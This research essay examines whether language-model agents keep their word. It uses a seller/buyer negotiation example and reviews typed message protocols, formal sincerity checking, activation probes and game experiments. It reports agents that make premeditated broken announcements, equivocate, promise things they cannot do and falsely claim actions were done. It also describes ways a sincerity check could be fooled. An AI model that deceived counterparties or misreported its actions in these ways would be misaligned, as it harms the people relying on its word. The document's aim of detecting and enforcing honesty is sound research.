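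Free text also makes it easy to be vague. Of the utterances that Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", and only 2.2% were false statements. These labels were more stable, with 87.2% of utterances getting the same label in all three runs. A seller's agent could use the same tactic by writing "we should be able to keep the price around $5,000", which encourages the buyer to stop looking for other suppliers but promises her very little. A form with spaces for a price and an end date would make the agent either commit to terms or visibly leave the spaces blank.

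### The costs and gains of typed messages

In *G2CP*, Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026) tested typed messages between language-model agents that diagnose faults in industrial machines. Each message has one of seven types, such as *request* or *inform*, and an operation on a shared knowledge graph, a database of parts, faults and repair procedures and the links between them. For example, an agent that needs a repair procedure for bearing B-4521 names that bearing and the kind of link to follow, so the receiving agent can't look up a different bearing by mistake.

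They compared this system with agents that wrote to one another in English, agents that exchanged JSON (a common format for structured data), and a single agent working alone. All four used the same graph and language models to answer 500 artificial questions about a hydraulic press.

| Measure | English | JSON | Single agent | G2CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
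| Claims without support in the graph | 23% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Tokens (units of text) used per question | 2,847 | 2,134 | 1,456 | 768 |
| Average response time | 4.2 s | 3.8 s | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |

On 21 real cases from two companies, G2CP diagnosed 18 correctly, while the agents that wrote in English diagnosed 11 correctly. G2CP found the correct repair procedure in 17 cases, compared with 9 for the English-writing agents.

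These large gains seem to come mostly from exact content. Accuracy fell from 90% to 74% when Ben Khaled and Monticolo removed the setting for how many links to follow, and to 82% when they instead removed exact names for parts and faults. They did not test G2CP without its seven message types, so the experiment can't show how much the labels for force contributed. The modest improvement from JSON also suggests that structure does not help much unless both agents know exactly which bearing they are discussing.

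The G2CP paper estimates that building a graph where none exists takes 200 to 500 hours, and agents can't use the graph to find anything it leaves out. One of the three real cases that G2CP got wrong involved a custom part that was missing from the graph. Another involved an "intermittent noise", which was too vague to match to an entry. Entries can also be out of date. In G2CP, an *inform* commits the sender only to the result being in the graph. If the graph still contains last night's figure of 40 units, the seller's agent can keep that commitment and still mislead the buyer.

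None of the seven types is a promise. The closest is *propose*, which suggests an operation and commits the receiver to evaluate it and reply. A *request* commits the receiver to carry out the operation, even if the receiver has not agreed to it. Ben Khaled and Monticolo base their commitments partly on the work of Fornara and Colombetti, who held that no agent can directly commit another. Making requests binding may suit four agents that one company built to serve the same user, but not a buyer and a seller.

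### Free text with a typed record

An agent could instead write freely and attach a typed record of what it asserts and commits to. Liu lists several recent systems that bring commitments back into messages between language-model agents, for instance as typed certificates. The signed cart in Google's payments protocol is already a record of this kind for a single purchase. For the message "we hold the price at $5,000 until Friday if you confirm by Wednesday", the record might be:

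| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Commitment |
| Debtor | Seller |
| Creditor | Buyer |
| Condition | The buyer or her agent replies "confirm" by 17:00 on Wednesday |
| Outcome | 40 units cost $5,000, excluding delivery, if ordered by 17:00 on Friday |
| Approved by | Sales manager |

The record specifies details that the sentence left open, such as what counts as confirming and whether the price includes delivery. A record for the stock message could give the figure's source and the time of the count. To record "a technician will call you tomorrow", the agent would have to mark it as either a prediction or a commitment by the seller.

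With a record, the speaker has to classify the message, not the reader. This is fairer to the buyer, because the seller's agent is better placed to know whether it is making an offer. The record also lets a program hold back any price commitment that lacks the sales manager's approval, without interpreting the English. But the agent may put a promise in the text and leave it out of the record. Someone still has to read the text to catch this, although checking it against a short list of declared commitments should be easier than classifying every sentence.

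### When the text and the record disagree

The record above sets a deadline of five o'clock on Wednesday, so a buyer who reads only the sentence may confirm at eight that evening and be too late. The conflict would be plainer if the sentence offered the price until Friday and the record offered it until Thursday.

When the text and the record conflict, it seems better to decide which prevails by what the parties agreed and what the recipient saw. If the record always prevailed, programs could act on it without reading the text, but a human buyer who never opened the record would lose a day, and the seller would have a reason to put generous terms in the text and strict ones in the record. If the text always prevailed, the buyer's software would have to interpret the message before relying on any record, which would make the record much less useful.

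| Text | Record | Two companies that agreed the record prevails | A person who saw only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price held until Friday | Until Friday | Friday | Friday |
| Price held until Friday | Until Thursday | Thursday | Friday |
| Price held until Friday | No entry | No commitment | Friday |
| "We'll try to hold the price" | Until Friday | Friday | No firm promise from the text |

A court might well reach similar results, because the reasoning behind apparent authority supports them and because courts often read unclear terms against whoever drafted them. In the last row, the buyer could presumably accept the firmer offer if she found the record, since the seller did send it.

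The hardest case is a thread where the human buyer reads "Friday" and her own agent reads "Thursday". If her agent's knowledge counts as hers, she can't say the seller misled her. The dispute between Quoine and B2C2 depended on a similar question of whose knowledge counts when programs make the deal. The buyer can reduce this risk by requiring her agent to report any mismatch before it confirms. A program can compare dates and amounts fairly easily, so the seller's system could also block a mismatched message before sending it.

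Liu's design sends disagreements between agents to people. Before two agents sign a change to a commitment, the receiving agent reads the facts, records its own judgment, and then opens the sender's conclusion. If their conclusions differ, the agents' principals get one report showing both side by side. For the price offer, the buyer's agent could read the English sentence, write down what it thinks the seller is promising, and then open the seller's record. If it opened the record first, it might adopt the seller's reading.

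Liu found some evidence for this worry in 1,908 trials with one model. When the model had limited means of checking, it adopted a wrong claim 54.2% of the time if it saw the claim before recording its own answer, and 31.6% of the time if it saw the claim afterward. With full means of checking, it adopted a wrong claim it saw first only 4.2% of the time. Liu calls these results exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. The prompts for the two orders also differed in length, which may explain part of the difference between them.

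An easier precaution is to generate the binding sentence from the record. The agent could write the greeting and the explanation itself, and a template would supply "Price held at $5,000 until 17:00 on Friday if you confirm by 17:00 on Wednesday." The deadline in the message would then match the one in the record unless the template had a fault. But the agent might still add "don't worry if you're a few hours late". The buyer could reasonably take that as an extension, which the record would not show.

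## Whether an outsider can verify what an agent means

A typed record can establish that the seller is obliged to offer the buyer a price of $5,000 until Friday. It does not show that the seller's agent intended to hold that price when it made the offer, or that the buyer's agent understood the offer in the same way. Someone who asks whether an agent "means what it says" may be asking about its intention, about whether both agents understood the offer in the same way, or only about whether the agent will do what it said.

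| Question about "we hold the price until Friday" | What the checker must examine | Who can usually do this |
|---|---|---|
| Did the seller's agent intend to hold the price? | The agent's program, and its state when it sent the message | The seller, or the company that built the agent |
| Did both sides understand the same offer? | How each side interprets the message | The two sides together |
| Did the seller hold the price? | The public record of messages and prices | Anyone who can read the record |

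What an agent intends can differ from what it does and from what the other party understands. A seller may sincerely intend to hold the price, and do so, while the buyer wrongly thinks the price includes delivery. Or an agent may plan on Monday to raise the price on Thursday, then leave it unchanged because no better offer arrives.

Conduct is the easiest of these to check. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues treat checking an agent's conformance to a public protocol as a central issue when agents negotiate in open societies (*Logic-based Agent Communication Protocols*). But the buyer can't tell from the record whether the agent will break its promise, so she would also like evidence of its intention before she turns down other suppliers.

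### Sincerity as a property of a program

A standard such as FIPA's puts a condition on the sender of each message. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) treats that condition as a specification, like the requirement that a sorting program return its list in order. Checking whether an agent uses its messages properly then means checking whether a program meets its specification. Wooldridge calls this the problem of conformance testing.

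Suppose an agent with program π is in state s when it sends the message μ. Let T(π, s) be a logical description of the program and its state, and let C(μ) be the condition that the language attaches to the message. The agent conforms if:

`T(π, s) ⊨ C(μ)`

C(μ) must be true in every situation that fits the description T(π, s). A language has a verifiable semantics if an independent observer can work out whether this holds.

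For the seller's agent to assert "40 units are in stock", FIPA mainly requires that the agent believe the figure. An observer can learn from a description of the program that the variable *stock_level* holds 40, but not what the agent believes. Inferring the belief requires a rule, such as that whenever *stock_level* holds n, the agent believes there are n units. FIPA supplies no such rule, and Wooldridge argues that nobody knows how to attribute FIPA's mental states to programs in general. The seller's programmer could write a rule for this program, but the buyer would have to trust it, because the program might also contain a second variable, *real_stock*, that holds 25.

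FIPA states its conditions in a logic that can combine beliefs, intentions and statements about all objects of a kind. According to unsigned notes on Wooldridge's 1998 paper *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, no procedure can decide every question of conformance in that logic. Even with an agreed rule about beliefs, an observer might therefore never reach an answer.

The paper's formal framework for n agents has 2n + 4 parts: a program and a set of possible states for each agent, the language in which the agents communicate, the language that states the conditions, and an interpretation for each language. The paper also gives two simpler versions in which conformance can be decided, one with conditions stated in ordinary propositional logic and the other with conditions stated in a logic of knowledge tied to the states of programs.

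According to the notes, checking is co-NP-complete in both versions. An observer can prove a violation by producing one situation in which T(π, s) is true and C(μ) is false. Proving that no such situation exists can take much longer, and no known method is always fast. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million situations, and each further fact doubles the number. A verifiable language therefore has a check, but it may be slow. For a stock program with a few dozen facts, this worst case may not matter much, since software for such problems often avoids most of the search.

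Designers who want messages that others can check have two main options. They can drop conditions on the speaker's mental state, as Singh did by defining messages in terms of commitments. Pitt and Mamdani proposed something similar in 1999, defining messages by how agents may use them within a protocol. Or designers can keep a condition on the speaker but define it in terms of the program's states, so that those states determine whether it is met. A designer who does neither can still use FIPA's definitions as advice to programmers, but outsiders will not be able to tell who has followed it.

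### Knowledge in place of belief

Wooldridge took the second option in 1999 and replaced belief with knowledge, which computer scientists had already defined in a way that applies to any program. An agent's local state consists of its place in the program and the contents of its memory. The agent knows p if p is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the agent has that same local state.

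In his language, an agent may inform another that p only if it knows p. This condition can be checked against the program, but it is much stricter than FIPA's. Suppose the seller's agent copies the stock figure each night and has 40 in memory. Fifteen units may have left since then without changing the agent's state, so the agent does not know that 40 are in stock. It breaks the rule if it says so, even if all 40 are still there. It may write "last night's record lists 40 units", because a program always knows the values of its own variables.

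The change makes sincerity checkable but no longer distinguishes a liar from an honest agent with an outdated record. Both fail the condition, so the buyer still cannot tell which one she is dealing with. The definition is also generous about what an agent knows. If an agent's memory lists every sale, the agent counts as knowing the total, even if it has never added the sales up and has no instructions for doing so.

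Wooldridge's language also has two kinds of promise, which he considered missing from both KQML and FIPA's standard. With *commit*, an agent guarantees to perform an action before some condition becomes true. With *refrain*, it guarantees not to perform an action until then. Once the buyer has confirmed, "we hold the price" is a case of *refrain*, with raising the price as the action and the end of Friday as the condition. Writing □ for "at all times from now on" and W for "until, or forever", the rule is:

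`□ (agent sends refrain(raise, Friday ends) → K_agent (¬raise W Friday ends))`

The agent must therefore know, not just intend, that it will not raise the price. If its program would obey a manager who ordered an increase on Thursday, it does not know this and is not allowed to make the promise. Few businesses would give up the power to overrule their own sales software, so few of their agents could promise anything under this rule. The rule also has a gap, because it covers only the agent's own actions and separate software could still reprice the goods overnight.

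Wooldridge illustrates the method with an eight-line program. It sets x to 5 and promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It then adds 1 to x until x is 7 and makes the announcement. Another line would announce that x is not 5, but the program can reach that line only if the announcement is true, and it never reaches it. To prove that the program conforms, one derives its full logical description and shows that the rule for each message follows from it. Wooldridge calls the proof straightforward but somewhat lengthy. A sales agent's program is far longer, so the method needs automation.

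### Checking an agent's beliefs in MABLE

Model checking is an automatic alternative to writing proofs. A program works through every possible run of a system and reports any that break a given rule. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) applied it to the meaning of messages, using a programming language called MABLE. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes the full language and its use.

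MABLE looks much like the common language C, but each agent also has sets of facts labelled as its beliefs, desires and intentions. These can be nested, so the seller's agent can have a belief about what the buyer's agent intends. The programmer adds a belief with an *assert* statement and removes it with *retract*. This settles by definition what FIPA left open, since a MABLE agent believes that 40 units are in stock if that fact is in its set of beliefs. The programmer then writes a claim about the system, such as:

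`□ (seller sends inform(stock = 40) → seller believes stock = 40)`

MABLE translates the program and the claim into a form that SPIN, an existing model checker, can process. In the test by Wooldridge and colleagues, two agents each hold three beliefs, choose one at random and tell the other. SPIN confirmed that the first agent never sent "a = 10" without believing it. When the researchers deleted the line that gave the agent this belief and let it send messages unconditionally, the claim failed. When a claim fails, the programmer receives an example of a run that violates it.

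The programmer defines each message type in a separate file, so the same agent can be tested under different rules. If the file makes belief a precondition of *inform*, an agent that tries to send something it does not believe has to wait until it does, possibly forever. This is regimentation applied to sincerity. A buyer who asks about stock would get silence from an agent that tries to lie, instead of a false figure. The file also defines how receivers interpret a message. It can make the buyer's agent believe whatever it hears, or conclude only that the seller wants it to believe the figure.

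Unlike Wooldridge's earlier language, MABLE can distinguish lies from mistakes. An agent in MABLE learns the value of a global variable by observing it, and its belief goes out of date if another agent later changes the value. Suppose the seller's agent observes 40 units in stock, the warehouse ships 15, and the agent then reports 40. The claim that the agent believes what it reports holds, but the claim that the figure it reports is always correct fails. The seller would learn that its agent is honest and that the timing of the stock checks needs fixing.

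Wooldridge and colleagues also checked a version of the contract net, the bidding protocol, with one manager, two bidders and about 250 lines of code. One property they checked was that, once the manager has advertised a task, some agent eventually gets it. Each check took about six minutes on a PC with a 500 MHz processor. Computers are now much faster, but the number of states grows so quickly with program size that speed helps less than one might expect. They had considered basing MABLE on a richer style of programming like Java's, but decided against it because the number of states would almost certainly have made verification impossible. Nested beliefs cause a similar problem, so MABLE creates them only where a program needs them.

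A MABLE system is also closed: it takes no input from outside while it runs. To check a sales agent, the programmer must write a second agent to play the customer, and the result covers only what that second agent can do. This is a reasonable approximation when real customers choose from a form, but it leaves out nearly everything a customer could write in English.

Another weakness is that a dishonest programmer could have the agent assert the belief that 40 units are in stock just before telling the buyer so, retract it just afterwards, and use *real_stock* to decide which orders to accept. SPIN would still report that the agent always believes what it says. This is Singh's objection about data structures labelled "beliefs", and it applies even if an inspector has full access to the program. To answer it, the inspector would have to show that the labelled facts also guide what the agent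 does, for example that it accepts an order for 40 only when it believes it has 40.

### What could replace the list of beliefs

MABLE works because someone has specified which parts of the program count as beliefs. Vieira and colleagues did the same for AgentSpeak, defining an agent's beliefs as whatever follows from its list of facts. A language model has no such specification. Its owner may have every number in the model and know every step of the calculation, yet be unable to say which patterns of numbers amount to believing that 40 units are in stock. The model also has too many possible states to search exhaustively. Access to the program is therefore not enough to check its sincerity.

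Researchers can try to learn the missing rule from examples. A probe is a small statistical model that reads some property from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In the simplest kind, a researcher collects statements that she knows to be true or false, records the activations h for each, and looks for weights w and a constant b such that:

`w · h + b > 0` for true statements, and `w · h + b < 0` for false ones

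She can then apply the probe while the seller's agent is writing "40 units are in stock". A negative score would suggest that the model represents that sentence as false. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) as showing that a model's internal states can diverge from what it writes, so there may be a mismatch for the probe to detect.

But a probe only estimates what MABLE could define. If the language model was right about almost every training statement, the probe may have learned to detect what is true, or what most people say, instead of what the model believes. A model that has read an out-of-date record may believe something false, and this is when the buyer wants to tell a lie from a mistake. Researchers can produce examples of lying by telling a model to lie, but a probe trained on them may learn to recognise the instruction rather than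 the lying. It could then miss a seller's agent that misstates its stock because this has led to more sales, without being told to lie.

A probe may also pick up information that the model carries but does not use, like a belief that a dishonest MABLE programmer asserts but the program never uses. One test is to alter the activations along the direction w and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the altered agent starts refusing orders for 40 units, the probe has found something that works as a belief about stock. If only the agent's wording changes, the probe may have found something about style.

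Using a probe requires the model's activations, which a buyer will not have. A seller that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have them either, so both would depend on the model's developer or on an auditor the developer gives access to.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts is much easier than using a probe. If the seller's agent writes "I'll say Friday to stop her looking elsewhere, then raise the price on Thursday", the buyer can see that it means to mislead her. Such a plan is strong evidence against the agent, but its absence is weaker evidence in the agent's favour. The written reasoning may omit what mattered to the decision, and an agent that knows the buyer will read it has the same motives to mislead her there as in the offer. Experiments can test whether written plans predict what agents do.

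### Plans, announcements and actions

Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play simple games for money or tokens. In each round, each agent first writes a private plan that includes its intended action. The agents then take turns announcing what they will do, each seeing the earlier announcements, before choosing their actions in private. After seeing the results, they rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings appear in the instructions for the next plan.

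Shi and colleagues combined the models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in 126 set-ups and ran 20 trials of ten rounds for each, for a total of about 126,000 agent-rounds. A companion study by some of the same researchers covers promises in games played only once.

An agent breaks its announcement if it does something other than what it announced. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement and the agent then followed that plan. The table covers groups of five copies of one model. The first figure is the percentage of announcements the agents broke. The second is the percentage of those breaks that were premeditated, calculated from the paper's breakdown of outcomes.

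| Game | Choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 96.7 / 100 | 26.7 / 98 | 98.4 / 100 |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home, where going pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3 / 32 | 36.6 / 74 | 98.6 / 100 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish from a lake that can collapse | 74.2 / 54 | 53.8 / 89 | 10.1 / 28 |
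| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not, where all lose if nobody does | 29.2 / 4 | 61.9 / 44 | 65.7 / 87 |
| Public Goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens to a shared pool | 25.5 / 92 | 19.8 / 92 | 87.6 / 95 |
| Weakest Link | Effort of 0 to 5, where the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3 / 76 | 0.0 / none | 25.0 / 75 |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link but broke most of them in Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama broke few in the fishing game and nearly all in the bar game. Shi and colleagues write that "the same model" broke anywhere from 0% to 98.6% of its announcements, but the first figure is Claude's and the second is Llama's. Llama had the widest range of any single model, from 10.1% to 98.6%. A buyer who sees an agent keep its word in one kind of deal therefore learns little about how it will behave in another.

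Shi and colleagues conclude that the breaks were mostly premeditated. This holds for 13 of the 17 combinations of model and game in which any breaks occurred. The exceptions are GPT-5.2 in the bar and volunteer games, Claude in the volunteer game, and Llama in the fishing game. In the combinations with the highest break rates, almost every break was premeditated.

The agents' plans also predicted their actions better in some cases than in others. In Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 announced something other than its plan in 19.7% of cases. It kept 93% of those announcements, although its plans implied that it would break them. In the bar game, Claude kept 45% of the announcements that differed from its plans, and in the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 kept none. An agent that had heard other announcements before making its own may have changed its mind, which would not be deceptive.

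Even where plan and action agree, the plan may not reveal an intention the agent already had. The instructions for the announcement and for the final choice both included the agent's own plan, so the plan could influence the actions it is supposed to explain. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured self-reported premeditation, and that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They also told every agent to maximise its own outcome and did not tell it that an announcement was binding. Their figures show what models do when a false announcement carries no penalty, and Shi and colleagues warn against using them as estimates for deployed systems.

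Break rates could also fall without anyone behaving better. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, all the Claude agents announced one dish and ordered the other, but only 6% did so in the second. Their payoffs show that they still ordered the expensive dish almost every time, so only their announcements had changed. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% to 5% over the ten rounds, while its payoff settled at about 5, which is what players earn if nobody contributes. Claude's rate in the same game fell from 100% to 8%, but its payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, so it had become more cooperative as well as more honest. A seller's record of kept promises therefore doesn't show whether those promises were generous or very small.

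### Saying "expensive" and ordering cheap

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner's payoff is the value of her own dish minus a fifth of the total bill. Switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one gives her $5 more value and adds $1.20 to her share, so she gains $3.80 whatever the others order. If all five therefore order the expensive dish, each ends up with $2, when each would have had $3 if they had all ordered the cheap one.

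GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke almost the same share of their announcements in this game, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents said "cheap", ordered the expensive option and earned $2.00 each, while the Llama agents said "expensive", ordered the cheap one and earned $2.99. The Llama agents' false announcements left nobody worse off, and each agent treated the others better than it had said it would.

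A check that only compares words with actions would give the two groups the same score. Finding exploitation also requires asking who gained from the mismatch and who lost. If the seller announces $5,000 and invoices $4,800, its words and conduct do not match, but the buyer is unlikely to complain. Even so, announcing a price higher than the seller would actually charge could harm her if she relied on it and cancelled the purchase.

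The agents' own trust ratings did not separate lying from defecting either, because a single scale covered both, with 1 standing for someone who "will definitely defect/lie". The Llama agents gave one another an average of 1.07, which was right about the lying but wrong about the defecting, since all of them were ordering cheap nearly every time.

### Groups that mix models

Agents from different makers might also interpret announcements differently. One may treat "I'll order cheap" as a commitment, and another as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing and bind nobody. Shi and colleagues think this difference explains their results from putting one Llama agent among four agents of another model in the Diner's Dilemma. In their account, the Llama agent relied on the others' announcements and cooperated, while the others ignored what it announced. When the Llama agent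 announced first, it earned $0.82 a round among GPT-5.2 agents, who earned $2.37, and $0.02 among Claude agents, who earned $2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after seeing the others' announcements.

The payoffs are clear, but the explanation for them is doubtful. The figures for the Claude groups would fit if the Claude agents always ordered expensive and the Llama agent ordered cheap about half the time. The Claude agents' average deception rate in these groups was only 14%, so they must usually have announced "expensive" and meant it. A Llama agent that took those announcements as binding would have had no reason to expect cooperation. In groups made up only of Llama agents, everyone announced "expensive", and Llama ordered cheap anyway. Llama seems to have lost money because it was often willing to order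 cheap, regardless of how it interpreted the announcements.

Shi and colleagues also measured how often agents' orders matched one another's announcements. Llama's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Llama would be expected to have the higher score if it had been the trusting party. However, the 80% figure does not necessarily mean that the Claude agents were following Llama, because an agent that always orders the expensive option will match anyone who announces "expensive".

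The losses also depended on the group and the game. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents, but two Llama agents playing with three Claude agents still did badly. Mixing Claude with GPT-5.2 produced almost no payoff gap, since both ordered the expensive option. In Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, differences between models were small.

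Shi and colleagues advise companies to test the combination of models they plan to use, because results for a model among its own copies do not predict how it will do among others. That advice is sound whichever explanation is right. They also suggest an experiment that tells the agents explicitly what an announcement means. If the gaps then disappeared, that would be much better evidence that the models had been interpreting announcements differently.

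### Confirming by restating

Payoffs are indirect evidence of how an agent understood a message, and asking the agent is easier. Before relying on the price offer, the buyer's agent can restate it in its own words and ask the seller's agent to approve or correct the restatement. This check doesn't require access to either agent's program.

A restatement that repeats the original words proves little. If the seller writes "we hold the price until Friday" and the buyer's agent replies "understood, you hold the price until Friday", the seller learns that the message arrived, but not whether "until Friday" includes Friday. A useful restatement applies the offer to cases where a misreading would show:

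| Question from the buyer's agent | Misunderstanding it would reveal |
|---|---|
| "If I confirm at eight on Wednesday evening, do I still get the price?" | The deadline is the end of the working day, not midnight |
| "If I order on Friday afternoon, do I pay $5,000?" | The price ends when Friday begins |
| "If your costs rise on Thursday, do I still pay $5,000?" | The offer was a forecast, not a promise |
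| "Is there anything to pay on top of the $5,000?" | Delivery is extra |

The same method would work in the Diner's Dilemma. Before the first round, the experimenters could ask each agent whether another player who announces "cheap" and then orders the expensive meal has broken an agreement. If Llama said yes and Claude said no, the experimenters would have direct evidence that the two agents read the announcement differently, although an agent might not act on the reading it gives.

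Agreement on a few cases does not prove agreement on all of them. The two sides may give the same answers to these four questions and still disagree about what happens if the goods arrive damaged. Questions are also most useful to someone who already suspects where the readings differ. The buyer's agent can improve its chances of finding a serious disagreement by asking only about cases where a different answer would cost the buyer a lot.

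Two agents built on the same model may misread a thread in the same way. They would then approve each other's restatements, even though the human buyer might have understood the thread differently. For a large order, it would therefore be sensible to show her the questions and answers too, or at least the ones about money and dates.

An agent that sends a confirmation also does not know whether it has arrived. When the seller's agent approves the restatement, the buyer's agent can acknowledge the approval, but then it does not know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, and so on. Wooldridge's 1999 language avoids part of this problem by making a sender wait until the receiver has taken its message. Agents that communicate by email need a rule instead, for example that an approval takes effect when it reaches the buyer.

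Restating an offer cannot show that an agent is sincere. An agent that plans to raise the price on Thursday can answer all four questions correctly, because lying about an offer requires understanding it. But its answers would make the lie harder to defend. If the seller's agent has written that the buyer will pay $5,000 even if costs rise, the seller can no longer say that the agent was only making a forecast, and the buyer does not have to prove what the seller's agent had in mind.

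## Where enforcement works best

A seller's agent can raise the price after confirming every detail of its offer. To prevent this, the seller can put a rule against it in the agent's instructions or train the model to follow the rule. A program can also check each message before delivery and hold back any that breaks the rule. This is called regimentation. Alternatively, someone can impose a sanction after the agent breaks the rule.

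| Place for the rule | What someone has to observe | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or training | Nothing while the agent is working | The model misreads the rule, ignores it or applies it too widely | Little to run, but the agent may refuse requests it could have met |
| Check before delivery | The message, and the facts or permissions it depends on | The program misreads a message, or the agent uses a channel the program does not cover | A check on every message, delays and false alarms |
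| Sanction afterwards | The violation, who committed it and who can pay | Nobody notices, or the penalty is too small | Investigations, and harm in the meantime |

A rule that the agent may not promise a price without the sales manager's approval can be enforced through an instruction, a checking program or a sanction. If the rule is only an instruction, the agent has to recognize that "we hold the price" is a promise. A checking program has to recognize this too, and it must be able to look up whether the manager approved. A sanction requires somebody to discover the promise and trace it to a party who can pay, and by then the buyer may have turned down another supplier.

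A rule that the agent must keep its promises is harder to check in advance, because nothing is wrong with Monday's message. The program can only intercept what the agent does later. If invoices also have to pass through it, as messages pass through AMELI's mediators, it can block an invoice for $5,500. But it can't block a technician's failure to call the buyer, because nothing passes through the program when that happens.

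### Announcements with nothing behind them

Several experiments show how language models behave under different kinds of enforcement, including none. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on one-off versions of the six games that some of the same researchers also used for repeated play. In each scenario, they told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. They covered every distinct combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five players, asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

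On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues also sorted the departures by who gained, assuming that the other players did what they had announced. Models departed 72.9% of the time when they could benefit without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could benefit at the group's expense.

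Some of these departures are hardly betrayals. In one of the paper's examples, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model announced a catch of two, and the others announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model catches only one fish, it saves the lake, but the study counts this as a lie.

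Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations that the nine models gave for 20,428 departures. When the paper's counts are added up, 54% of the explanations left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any change. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms such as "reconsidering", and 16% used words like "lie" or reasoned strategically about the announcement. On these counts, only four of the nine models broke promises without stated awareness of doing so, though Shi and colleagues conclude that most did. GPT-5-nano failed to acknowledge the change in 89% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 21%.

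The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so the model had not necessarily overlooked an announcement that its explanation left out. Still, a program that searched the explanations for admissions would have missed about half of the departures from announcements. Comparing each announcement with the action that followed would have found all of them.

One objection is that the models did not choose these promises. The researchers assigned the announcements, made them non-binding and told each model to maximise its payout. They reply that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break one of its own, but that does not follow, since a model choosing for itself might never have announced a catch that destroys the lake.

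The design also makes the main figure hard to interpret. The scenarios pair each possible announcement by the model with the same announcements by the others, so a model that ignored its own announcement would depart from it in half of the scenarios with two possible actions and in five sixths of those with six. That averages 66.7% over the six games, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The study is therefore weak evidence that models break promises they have chosen to make, but better evidence that an unenforced announcement has little influence on a model told to maximise its payout.

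### Promises the agent has no way to keep

Other promises are faulty from the start. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that promise to do something after their current turn when nothing in their tools or software can carry it out. An agent may offer to email a summary when it has no email tool. It may promise a reminder for nine the next morning, although it runs only when the user writes. Or it may say that a colleague will call when it has no way to ask one. If the seller's agent cannot assign technicians, "a technician will call you tomorrow" is an example of the last kind.

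A checking program can find a fault in an agent's message without waiting for later events, using only the message, the agent's actions during that turn and a list of what the agent can do.

Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," and gave them to agents in five set-ups. One had no tools. Another had only basic tools, such as a clock and a document search, which leave nothing in place for later. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or tickets for a human support team. A reply failed if it made an empty commitment, claimed an action that had not happened (such as "Done! Reminder set"), or promised something possible without calling the tool that would make it happen.

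Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about their limits. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies under the same conditions, mostly because it told users plainly what it could not do. It also judged the replies for the whole study, including its own. Its lower rate could come from its size, its training or both, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much training alone can achieve.

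The small models' failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. Tang and colleagues wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and these led to failures in 51.7% of replies without tools. The rate was 26.2% for requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands and 12.0% for customer-support requests. Requests to remember something for next time had the highest rate, at 82.0%.

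The agent's role also mattered. When the prompt made the agent a support assistant for a utility company, its failure rate without tools fell from 45.9% to 30.6%. But 27.3% of its promises were empty assurances about what a colleague or team would do, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. Giving the support agent a way to file tickets eliminated these failures. The seller's agent also speaks for an organisation, so it may be prone to the same failure.

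### Facts, directives and rewriting

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The first adds a short paragraph of facts to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second adds a card of directives to call the right tool immediately and never to promise a later action the agent has not arranged. The third runs a checker on each finished reply and has the same model rewrite any reply that fails.

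The table gives changes in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request the agent could have carried out. Without tools, the agent cannot carry out any of the requests, so over-refusal cannot occur.

| Remedy | Failures removed, no tools (from 45.9%) | Failures removed, with a scheduler (from 14.8%) | Over-refusal added, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | 20.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
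| Directive card | 40.6 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | 42.5 | 12.5 | 0.8 |

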